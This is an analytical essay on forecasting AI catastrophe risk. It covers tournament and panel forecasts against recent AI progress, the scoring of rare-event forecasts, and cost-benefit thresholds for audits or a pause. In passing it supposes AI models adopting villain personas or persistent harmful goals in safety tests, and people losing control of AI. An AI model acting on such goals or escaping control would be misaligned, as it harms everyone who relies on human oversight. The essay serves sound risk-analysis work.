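| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
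| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters gave the outcome in every row a lower probability than the experts did. Any single row favours the experts by only 2 or 4 to 1. The four together can't favour them by very much more, because language models improved faster than either group expected, and that probably explains most of the surprise in all four rows. If the outcomes were independent, their joint probability would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 by the experts', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

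Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

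The groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

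These algorithms are no help with extinction, for which a no-change forecast is simply 0%.

### What the missing correlation means

The institute also divided participants into quarters by their short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run much as everyone else did, so weighting people by these scores would barely change the result. Track records would have been more help in choosing between the long-run estimates if the two groups had differed. For example, if the most accurate quarter had said 0.1% and the least accurate 5%, there would have been some reason to lean towards 0.1%.

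It would be a mistake to conclude that forecasting skill has nothing to do with judging long-term risks. A correlation shrinks when either quantity is measured with noise, and both of these were. If $\rho$ is the true correlation, and $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures (the correlation you would get by measuring the same people twice), the expected result is

$$\rho\sqrt{r_x r_y}.$$

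Suppose scores on 38 questions have a reliability of 0.4 and long-run estimates have a reliability of 0.5. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.13. With 169 participants, chance often produces correlations that large, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

Nearly all the participants were also much better forecasters than the public, which makes it hard to detect a link between skill and anything else within the group. A score based partly on forecasts of the price of hydrogen may be a poor measure of the judgement needed to forecast AI.

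The result also gives no reason to favor the midpoint between the two groups' estimates. The people who say 3% or the people who say 0.38% may be right, and these scores are not evidence for either estimate.

### AI forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same kinds of people. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and the institute published the fifth wave of answers in February 2026.

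The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. A year later Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts with what had happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
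| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

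Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected progress between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. Todd also blames a habit of thinking in percentage points. On a curve of this kind, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

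The misses aren't independent here either, because better models raise both test scores and revenue. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. But the table includes Todd's own failed forecasts, and it would be hard to find a different selection that made the panel look too bullish about capabilities.

A different set of forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 points too low. In August 2025, Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than this group expected for the end of 2025. Most groups that have been scored underestimated AI, but an organiser who had asked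 this one would have got good forecasts.

Some forecasts made in 2026 looked wrong within months. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January prediction about the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate. By early March, the prediction already looked clearly too conservative. The same forecaster had predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer that prediction also seemed to have failed, but on closer inspection it was hard to tell.

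The largest miss was about mathematics. Todd reports that in December 2024 over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven. A median date only loosely constrains the probability of an early solution, though. Someone who thinks the chance is the same every year, and reaches 50% after 30 years, gives about 4% to the first 21 months. Todd had given 7% to AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Those were bad forecasts, but giving 4% to something that happened is a much smaller error than missing the date by 28 years suggests.

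### From faster progress to greater danger

Even if superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities, it doesn't follow that the risk of catastrophe is higher than they say without a further premise connecting ability to danger. How strongly the underestimate supports that conclusion also depends on what the superforecasters doubted.

In their answers to Carlsmith's six premises, the forecasters gave an 80% chance to powerful AI systems becoming feasible by 2070, and their overall estimate of catastrophe was 1%. If recent progress made it certain that such systems were feasible and left the other answers unchanged, the overall estimate would rise to 1.25%. The estimate was low mainly because of the later premises, above all the 5% chance they gave to people permanently losing control after AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. No benchmark has tested whether people would lose control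 in that situation.

Faster progress could also change the later premises, because researchers would have less time to learn how to make systems safe and governments would have less time to react. If that doubled the probability of losing control, from 5% to 10%, the total probability would double too. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns institutions and safety research and has to be made separately.

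The superforecasters might also tend to underestimate AI, which would affect both kinds of forecast. This tendency would have to be specific to AI, since they were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. Whether AI could outmanoeuvre people trying to regain control depends partly on its abilities, and someone who badly underestimated its mathematical ability may underestimate its strategic ability for the same reason. I think this is the best reason to adjust their estimates upward, although nobody can say by how much.

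Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI's test scores far exceeded forecasts but its overall economic effect did not, so a sceptic can argue that its power to do harm may lag behind the scores too. However, this is only a year or two of evidence, and a system that could seize power need not affect employment first.

### Decades instead of years

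There are few good studies of long-range forecasts, because somebody has to write down probabilities and somebody else has to score them decades later. In one of the best, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues scored experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly: which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts.

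That result gives some reason to ask who does best on short-range questions in the same subject. In the XPT, domain experts had the lead on AI, but only on questions about test scores. Borders are also easier to forecast than AI, because someone predicting in 1997 that a given border would still be there in 2022 could rely on centuries of slow change, and AI forecasters have no such history to rely on.

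Rare events are a separate difficulty. Nassim Taleb and others called superforecasting a "masquerade" because tournaments can't measure the risk of extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that this was never the aim. The tournaments, which American intelligence agencies sponsored, asked about events that would be settled soon and that the question writers judged 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 of these questions, the superforecasting project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, a control group and a prediction market for intelligence analysts. Tetlock and colleagues expect the gains from their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the gains disappear.

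Their rough figures for skill show part of the reason. A superforecaster who raises the alarm for half of the events that will happen also raises it for 16% of those that won't. An ordinary forecaster who catches half raises it for 31% of those that won't. If 30% of the possible events happen, an event follows 57% of the superforecaster's alarms and 41% of the ordinary forecaster's. If only 1% happen, the figures are 3.1% and 1.6%. The superforecaster is still better, but with so few alarms correct, it would take a very long record to notice the difference.

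### A hundred questions and no disaster

Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent disasters and none of them happens. If the true rate was 1%, the chance of this was $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If the true rate was 3%, it was $0.97^{100}$, or 4.8%. The record therefore favours 1% over 3% by about 8 to 1. Someone who had thought 3% eight times as likely as 1% beforehand would now find the two rates about equally likely. If one disaster had happened, the record would favour 1% by only 2.5 to 1.

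For smaller probabilities the evidence builds up more slowly:

| Rates compared | Odds for the lower rate after 100 questions with no event | Questions with no event needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 7.7 to 1 | 147 |
| 0.38% and 3% | 14 to 1 | 113 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 2.5 to 1 | 332 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 1.1 to 1 | 3,327 |

The number of questions needed is roughly three divided by the difference between the two rates. The second row uses the XPT groups' medians for extinction from AI and gives 113 questions. That isn't an absurd number, but the questions would have to be about independent events that one group puts at 0.38% and the other at 3%, and that resemble extinction closely enough for the result to carry over.

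Independence is the harder condition to meet. An organiser could write 100 questions about AI accidents in 2027, one for each country or company. The answers would mostly depend on how well the same few models behave, so a year without accidents might provide only as much evidence as two or three independent questions. Asking about different years helps, but then collecting the record takes decades, and the models in the last year will have little in common with those in the first.

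### Mathematical claims that have been settled

Forecasts about conceptual claims can't be checked by counting disasters. The closest thing to a track record comes from mathematics, where people hold strong opinions about unproved claims for decades, based on arguments and failed attempts at proof, and a proof sometimes shows who was right. The comparison is imperfect because mathematical terms are exact, while a conceptual claim may depend on a term like "role-playing", whose meaning no proof can settle.

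In 2018, Ryan Williams, who studies computational complexity at MIT, published probabilities for several open problems. The most famous is whether P equals NP, meaning whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Williams gave an 80% probability that P does not equal NP. Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, objected that the remaining 20% was nearly 20 points too high. Neither estimate can be scored until somebody proves the answer.

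One claim on which Williams had taken a side has been decided. To find out whether a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables can be made true, you can try every combination of values, which takes about $2^n$ steps. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) says roughly that no method does much better in general, not even one that takes $1.999^n$ steps. Williams had said in an interview with Peterman, in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, that he did not believe SETH, and had agreed that this was a minority view.

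*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that in October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted a weaker claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) adds that OpenAI published a computer-checkable version of its proof. Since SETH implies ETH, SETH is also false, and Williams was right.

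It is less clear how much credit this deserves as a forecast. Williams told Peterman that the truth of SETH was almost irrelevant to him, because looking for a way to break it kept giving him good ideas for other problems. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but if he held the belief because it was useful, it wasn't quite a credence.

The refutation also shows that a claim can be false while much of what people cared about remains true. According to Voss, Anthropic's method is faster than trying every combination only when the formula has more than $10^{10000}$ variables. Someone who believed ETH because such problems are hard in practice would lose the bet but could keep working exactly as before.

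Three weeks earlier, mathematicians had learned that another set of assumptions was wrong. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm, found by Anthropic's model Claude, that slightly beats the textbook methods for two standard problems. One is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other is to find the shortest routes between all points in a network. Both can be turned into a problem about triangles in networks that many researchers had regarded as "one of the most reliably hard problems" in the field. Phrases like this don't state a probability and so can't be given a Brier score, which means the episode doesn't show whether anyone who was 95% confident should have been 80% confident.

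People trusted these assumptions partly because decades of attempts to refute them had failed. The two researchers had also tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. But a failed search is good evidence only if the searchers would probably have found what they were looking for if it existed. Here they had mostly used similar tools, and the refutation relied on a different identity. An argument that AI must be hard to align because nobody has yet found a method has the same weakness, and so does an argument that it must be safe because nobody has yet described a convincing disaster.

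The new algorithm refuted several related hypotheses at once, because earlier work had shown how to turn one problem into another. Anyone who had collected credences in all of them would therefore have only one independent test question, not a dozen.

A few upsets shouldn't lead anyone to distrust every consensus. Fortnow pointed out in 2018 that people who doubt that P differs from NP focus on the surprises and ignore the vast majority of theorems that turned out as expected. He also wrote that complexity theory had seen no surprise as big as the early ones since the early 1990s, which is no longer true. Williams told Peterman that surprises happen all the time when people look for faster algorithms, but rarely when they try to prove that none exists. The October 2026 results fit this pattern, since they all came from faster algorithms.

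William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on whether P equals NP. His *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* reports that the share who think they differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Those answers can't be scored yet, but some of the answers about when the problem will be solved can. In 2002, 17 of the 100 respondents wrongly expected a solution before 2020. In 2012, only two of 152 did. If we read the 17% as the group's credence, it was a respectable forecast of something that didn't happen, but that reading is generous because each respondent gave a date and not a probability.

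Anyone building such a record from old forecasts should check that the claim was really settled. Metaculus' *Is Graph Isomorphism solvable in Polynomial Time?* (2015) was about another open problem, whether computers can quickly tell if two networks have the same structure. The site resolved the question as "No" in 2017, when its forecasters' combined probability was 15%. But in 2018 Gasarch's respondents still split 52 to 56 on the problem, and the experts among them mostly thought the answer was yes. The "No" presumably meant that nobody had found a proof by the deadline. It should not count as a success for people who doubted the mathematical claim, because nobody knows whether that claim is true.

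### Checks that need no outcome

Gasarch's 2019 poll also shows whether some respondents' answers were consistent with each other. If P equals NP, the answers to at least five of the poll's other questions follow. For example, computers could factor large numbers quickly. Eight to ten of the people who said P equals NP answered each of these five questions, for a total of 47 answers. Five of those answers contradicted the respondent's own view that P equals NP, and Gasarch thought the people who gave them were confused.

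Nobody on the other side failed the test, but they had no way to fail it, because if P and NP differ, either answer to each of the five questions is possible. Their results are therefore not evidence that they were more careful. Questions about AI have the same asymmetry. Someone who gives extinction a 40% probability must give at least 40% to every step it requires, so a single lower answer is a contradiction, while someone who gives it 0.1% can put almost any number on any one step. Organisers who count contradictions should therefore compare people only where they had the same opportunity to make them.

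Williams's published likelihoods pass a similar test. If P equals NP, then the corresponding classes of much longer computations (EXP and NEXP) are also equal, and if those are equal, then NEXP equals its mirror image, coNEXP. Coherent probabilities therefore can't fall along the chain, and Williams's rise from 20% to 55% to 80%. Fortnow thought P = NP almost impossible and found NEXP = coNEXP hard to fathom, which is also coherent. The two disagree about nearly everything in the chain, but a test of coherence can't show whose probabilities are more accurate.

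Some evidence links coherence with accuracy. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found that giving more weight to coherent respondents improved combined forecasts on questions with known answers.

Organisers can also ask the same person again. When Peterman reminded Williams that he had given only 45% to EXP and NEXP being different, Williams asked, "Did I really say 45%?" and then explained why he found it plausible that they were equal. He also recalled that his 80% for P and NP had been about 75% until a colleague objected. These are small inconsistencies from someone who had thought about the questions for years. By contrast, Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe varied tenfold with his mood, and superforecasters' ratings of the near-term questions in the interview study barely correlated with their own ratings two months earlier.

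The organiser should retest people after a few weeks, without showing them their first answers, and ask what they have learned in between. If someone says 2% in March and 10% in April but has learned nothing new, neither figure is precise. The geometric mean of the odds gives 4.5%, which is probably better than either.

A group's median can be stable even when its members' individual answers are not. Suppose each person's answer is typically off by a factor of five, at random in either direction. In the XPT, 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction, so their median would typically be off by a factor of only about 1.5. The eightfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters is much too large to be noise of this kind. If the gap persisted in a retest, organisers could at least rule out moods and careless mistakes as its cause.

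Dates need more care than probabilities. Clyde Kruskal told Gasarch in 2019 that he was sticking with 2036, the date he had given in the original poll, "so that I can be wrong only once". Fortnow said he would always answer 50 years in the future, so his date moves by a year every year. Someone who thinks a proof is equally likely in any year should expect the same wait whenever they are asked. An organiser who compared only the dates would treat Kruskal's answer as stable and mark Fortnow down, even though Fortnow's belief hadn't changed.

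## Using the numbers to set priorities

Governments have to decide whether to act on a forecaster's answers, even though answers that are coherent and hold steady in a retest may still be wrong. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't act on them. Shendruk was still quoting their essay in September 2026.

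### The case against using them

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, by deducing the probability from an accepted theory, or by having a good record. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from a reference class, a set of similar cases such as other drivers in the same city. Choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI risk, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

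Even thousands of relevant cases may not help us estimate the probability of an event that is extreme enough. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* takes a clear statistical pattern in the death tolls of over 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to the whole human race. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction within 50 years. But the pattern had held over only three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends it over another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the answer would be at least a thousand times smaller.

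Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, can infer from them how often large ones occur, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation AGI will need by comparing it with the brain, but they can't learn from that whether people would lose control of it.

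That leaves the forecaster's record, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no record could be long enough. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another knows it too, but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the Brier score would need on the order of a trillion questions to show with 95% reliability that the first is better, and the logarithmic score would need on the order of a hundred million. These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in which events happen outweighs the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with either score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. No one has such a record on AI, and collecting one would be difficult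 in practice, but it is mathematically possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring leads forecasters to report higher probabilities. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% for an event that happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster should report the top of their range. But a forecaster who considers 0.01% and 1% equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 0.5%, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

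Their conclusion is about government. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the release of open AI models, owes those people a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using the forecasts, so a charity choosing between grants can accept their whole argument and still use a probability.

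### What the replies establish

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that numbers express likelihood more clearly than words. An expert might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and say the same about the Andromeda galaxy, while percentages would show the difference. Neither the words nor the percentages show how much evidence the expert has. For example, a fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50% chance of landing heads, although we know more about the fair coin.

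Numbers can also be misread. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would expect an optimist's number to be about a thousand times lower.

Alexander also argues that some numbers are better than others. If good forecasters give a president a 17% chance of being impeached, an oil trader who relies on such forecasts will make more money over the years than one who picks numbers at random. The argument works for impeachments because the forecasters have a record on similar questions. For extinction, the argument assumes that their skill carries over, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

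Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, values probabilities partly because forecasters can update them as news arrives. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February they gave 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports forecasting when there is evidence to track, such as troop movements. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is comparable evidence about AI, and few people in the XPT changed their minds.

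Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because an event with a 1% chance can raise the probability of extinction at most a hundredfold, in this case to one in ten thousand. The error still supports Hickman's case for numbers, since nobody could have noticed it if the sceptic had only promised to become "much more concerned".

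Another reply is that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts on one. If restrictions would be worthwhile at any risk above 2%, a government that imposes none is behaving as if the risk were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is reasonable up to a point, since a jury can acquit a defendant it thinks 70% likely to be guilty without regarding 70% as a low probability. But a rule about the burden of proof does harm when it leads to the wrong decision, and nobody can estimate the expected harm from this one without some idea of the risk.

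Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which is a comparison between two probabilities. A reader soundly objected that evidence too poor to support an estimate of 10% is also too poor to support that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to accept 10% on a forecaster's authority, but they don't show that the risk is negligible or that restrictions would increase it.

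### Finding the threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates. One can check whether a policy does by finding the probability at which the decision would change. Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe without the policy, $f$ the share of that risk the policy removes, $L$ the loss if the catastrophe happens and $C$ the cost of the policy. The policy is worthwhile if $pfL$ is greater than $C$, so the threshold is

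$$p^*=\frac{C}{fL}.$$

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%, a 167-fold gap. For simplicity, we assume the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive.

Suppose a programme of independent safety audits costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk. If the risk is 20%, the audits save an expected 16 million lives. If it is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimate, they save an expected 96,000, at about $10,400 per life. If the government will pay $1 million to save a life, the audits are worth funding at any risk above 0.00125%, about a hundredth of the sceptics' estimate. Both groups should therefore support the audits, even if they never agree on the risk.

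People with very different expectations about AI agree on policies like this. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* was written by Narayanan and Kapoor with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has AI soon surpassing people at almost everything. Both groups endorsed independent audits, whistleblower protection, alignment research and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that today's AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems.

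Whether to pause AI development, by contrast, depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that a five-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people, but would delay medical advances that would have saved three million people a year, so 15 million people die who would have lived. If the risk is 20%, the pause saves an expected 160 million lives and is clearly worthwhile. If the risk is 0.12%, it saves fewer than a million and does far more harm than good. The threshold is about 1.9%, which is 15 million divided by 800 million (a tenth of the population).

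The threshold depends heavily on how well the pause works:

| Share of the risk that the pause removes | Threshold | Decision at 0.12% | Decision at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38% | Don't pause | Pause |
| 10% | 1.9% | Don't pause | Pause |
| 1% | 19% | Don't pause | Pause, just |
| None, or it adds to the risk | – | Don't pause | Don't pause |

A government that can't tell which group is right can calculate how large a chance the concerned group must have of being right for the pause to be worthwhile. With a threshold of 1.9%, the answer is about 9%. Whether the chance is that high may be easier to judge than the risk itself, but the calculation also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this approach: when the possible loss is enormous, even a small chance that the pessimists are right can justify drastic measures. If the government counted future generations, and so valued survival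 a hundred times as highly, the threshold would fall to 0.019%. Even the sceptics' estimate would then support a pause, so the remaining disagreement would be about ethics.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, says that a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. By the arithmetic above, a 5% chance would be enough if the shutdown removed at least 4% of the risk and cost no more than the pause.

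Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restrictions is largely about that proviso. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that limiting access to dangerous capabilities gains at most a few months, because open models soon catch up. They would rather spend on resilience, such as helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. They are in effect claiming that $f$ in the formula is small, which someone who puts the risk at 20% could accept.

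Some choices reverse because the same policy reduces one danger and increases another. Their earlier essay for the institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of releasing open models. If AI remains an ordinary technology, releasing them spreads power and gives defenders better tools. If AI leads to a superintelligence that nobody can control, it may be impossible to take the models back. A compromise between the two camps wouldn't help, so they suggest that governments fund research that could show which future is more likely. Such research is most valuable when the threshold lies between the two sides' estimates, as it does for the pause, and it wouldn't change the decision about the audits.

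### What an extra hour of work is worth

Once a funder has decided to work on alignment, the total risk matters much less. If one project would remove 2% of the risk from misaligned AI and another would remove 1% at the same cost, the first is better whether the risk is 20% or 0.12%. A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* imagines a decision-maker who learns that the risk is exactly 27.45% and still wants something that halves it. The commenter is right about choosing between ways to reduce the same risk, but a decision-maker choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics needs to know roughly how big each risk is.

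The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has set up an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, and Gowers agreed to advise it though he is unsure how worried to be. Cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves the same eight million expected lives whether the risk falls from 20% to 19.9% or from 0.12% to 0.02%. But the second cut is much harder to believe in, because the mathematicians would have to remove five-sixths of the risk. The total risk therefore limits what extra work can achieve, but doesn't measure what it would achieve. Tsimerman accepts that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than mathematics, at least in the short term, but thinks the problem needs everyone who can help.

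A low total may also depend on the work somebody proposes to cut, as with the asteroid that people would certainly deflect. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate about AI's dangers, notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun saw no existential risk because he expected people to solve the problem. High totals are just as ambiguous. One person may say 80% because they think nothing would help, and another because they think governments won't sign a treaty that would cut the risk to 10%. Only the second person has a reason to campaign for the treaty.

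A smaller risk can be the better one to work on if it is more neglected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that misaligned AI takes over, and the world spends $500 million a year on preventing it. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that people use AI to seize power, and the world spends $20 million a year on preventing that. If each doubling of spending removes 5% of either risk, another $10 million a year would cut the first by about 0.015 percentage points and the second by about 0.09. The extra money would reduce the smaller risk about six times as much because so much less is already spent on it.

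This may be how AI safety leaders were thinking at the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. Their median answer to the question about extinction and disempowerment was 25%. The organisers also asked whether the community should give various problems more or fewer resources "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled takeover by humans scored +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more resources for it, while takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. One respondent explained that all the problems deserved much more support, so the answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected.

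The average of −0.14 is a very slight lean, and it would have been zero if eight people had answered one step higher. It also combines opposing views, because those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

A critic suspected, but called it a wild guess, that respondents had read the question in two ways. Some may have imagined the whole budget growing and voted for more of everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one problem meant less for another. A −1 from the second group could mean "important, but move a little money elsewhere". The organisers could check the individual answers, since the pluses and minuses of anyone who assumed a fixed budget should roughly balance. Next time they could ask respondents to divide an extra $100 million.

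The respondents also chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options, while advocacy and policy were near the top. In essays shared at the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field is short of talented people, not money. If so, extra funding for technical research may achieve little for now, however dangerous misaligned AI is.

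### When a conceptual claim decides

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two alignment projects. The first would train models to keep a stable character, so that they stop slipping into the part of a villain. The second would look for harmful goals that persist whatever part a model is playing. Their value depends on whether models' bad behaviour in tests is mostly role-play:

| Share of misalignment risk removed | If it is role-play | If it is not |
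|---|---|---|
| Stable character | 2% | 0.5% |
| Persistent goals | 0.8% | 2% |

If the credence in role-play is $c$, the first project removes an expected $0.5+1.5c$ percent of the risk and the second removes an expected $2-1.2c$ percent. The two reductions are equal when $c$ is 56%.

The respondent in the first section had a credence of 70% in role-play if misunderstanding the task counts, and 45% if it doesn't. A funder would favour the stable-character project at 70% and the search for persistent goals at 45%. Here the funder should use 45%, because giving a model a more stable character won't stop it from misunderstanding a task. A funder who had seen only "70% role-play" would have chosen the wrong project. The calculation doesn't use the total risk of catastrophe.

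The funder could also pay for the experiment that removes the villain's cues from safety tests. Suppose, as before, that it gives a "yes" with 80% probability if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. A "yes" would raise the funder's credence from 45% to 62% and change its choice of project, while a "no" would lower its credence to 21%. Waiting for the result before choosing would remove an expected 1.56% of the risk, compared with 1.46% for choosing now. That improvement of about 7% would justify a cheap experiment, but not one that used a fifth of the budget.

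### How published figures mislead

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2024 that "the risk [of the existential threat] is more than 50 percent". He added that he doesn't usually say this because other people think the risk is lower, and that considering the opinions of everybody he knows gives 10% to 20%. The higher number is his own impression, and the lower one is what he thinks is plausible after hearing from others. A reader who sees only the first half of his answer, and later comes across the lower number, will think he changed his mind.

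Hinton's 10% to 20% is also easy to count twice. Scribner lists it with Elon Musk's estimate of around 20% and the 10% to 25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton says his estimate already includes other people's opinions, so the three are not as independent as they look. titotal describes how this can create a false consensus. A prominent thinker puts the probability of some new danger at 5%, a few others start from that number when making their own estimates, and soon 5% is the moderate position. If the first person had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position. Language models can add hundreds more estimates that seem independent but draw on the published surveys.

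Comparing figures with different definitions is a common mistake, and titotal makes it too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test of answer formats, the public's median estimate for extinction from any cause was 5% in percentages and 1 in 15 million in the "1 in X" format. For extinction from AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million. titotal compares the 5% with the 1 in 30 million and finds a drop of six orders of magnitude. The mix-up only doubles an already enormous ratio, so titotal's conclusion still holds. Mixing definitions matters more with the estimates of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, because a newspaper could report either of two very different figures as Christiano's p(doom). In 2023, Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period.

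The probability given to one event can sometimes set an upper limit on the probability of another. Harford reports that the Automatic AI Risks Outlook's AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050. These forecasters must therefore put the chance of extinction by 2036 at less than 5%, although nobody asked them about it, while Evan Hubinger puts it at more than 10%.

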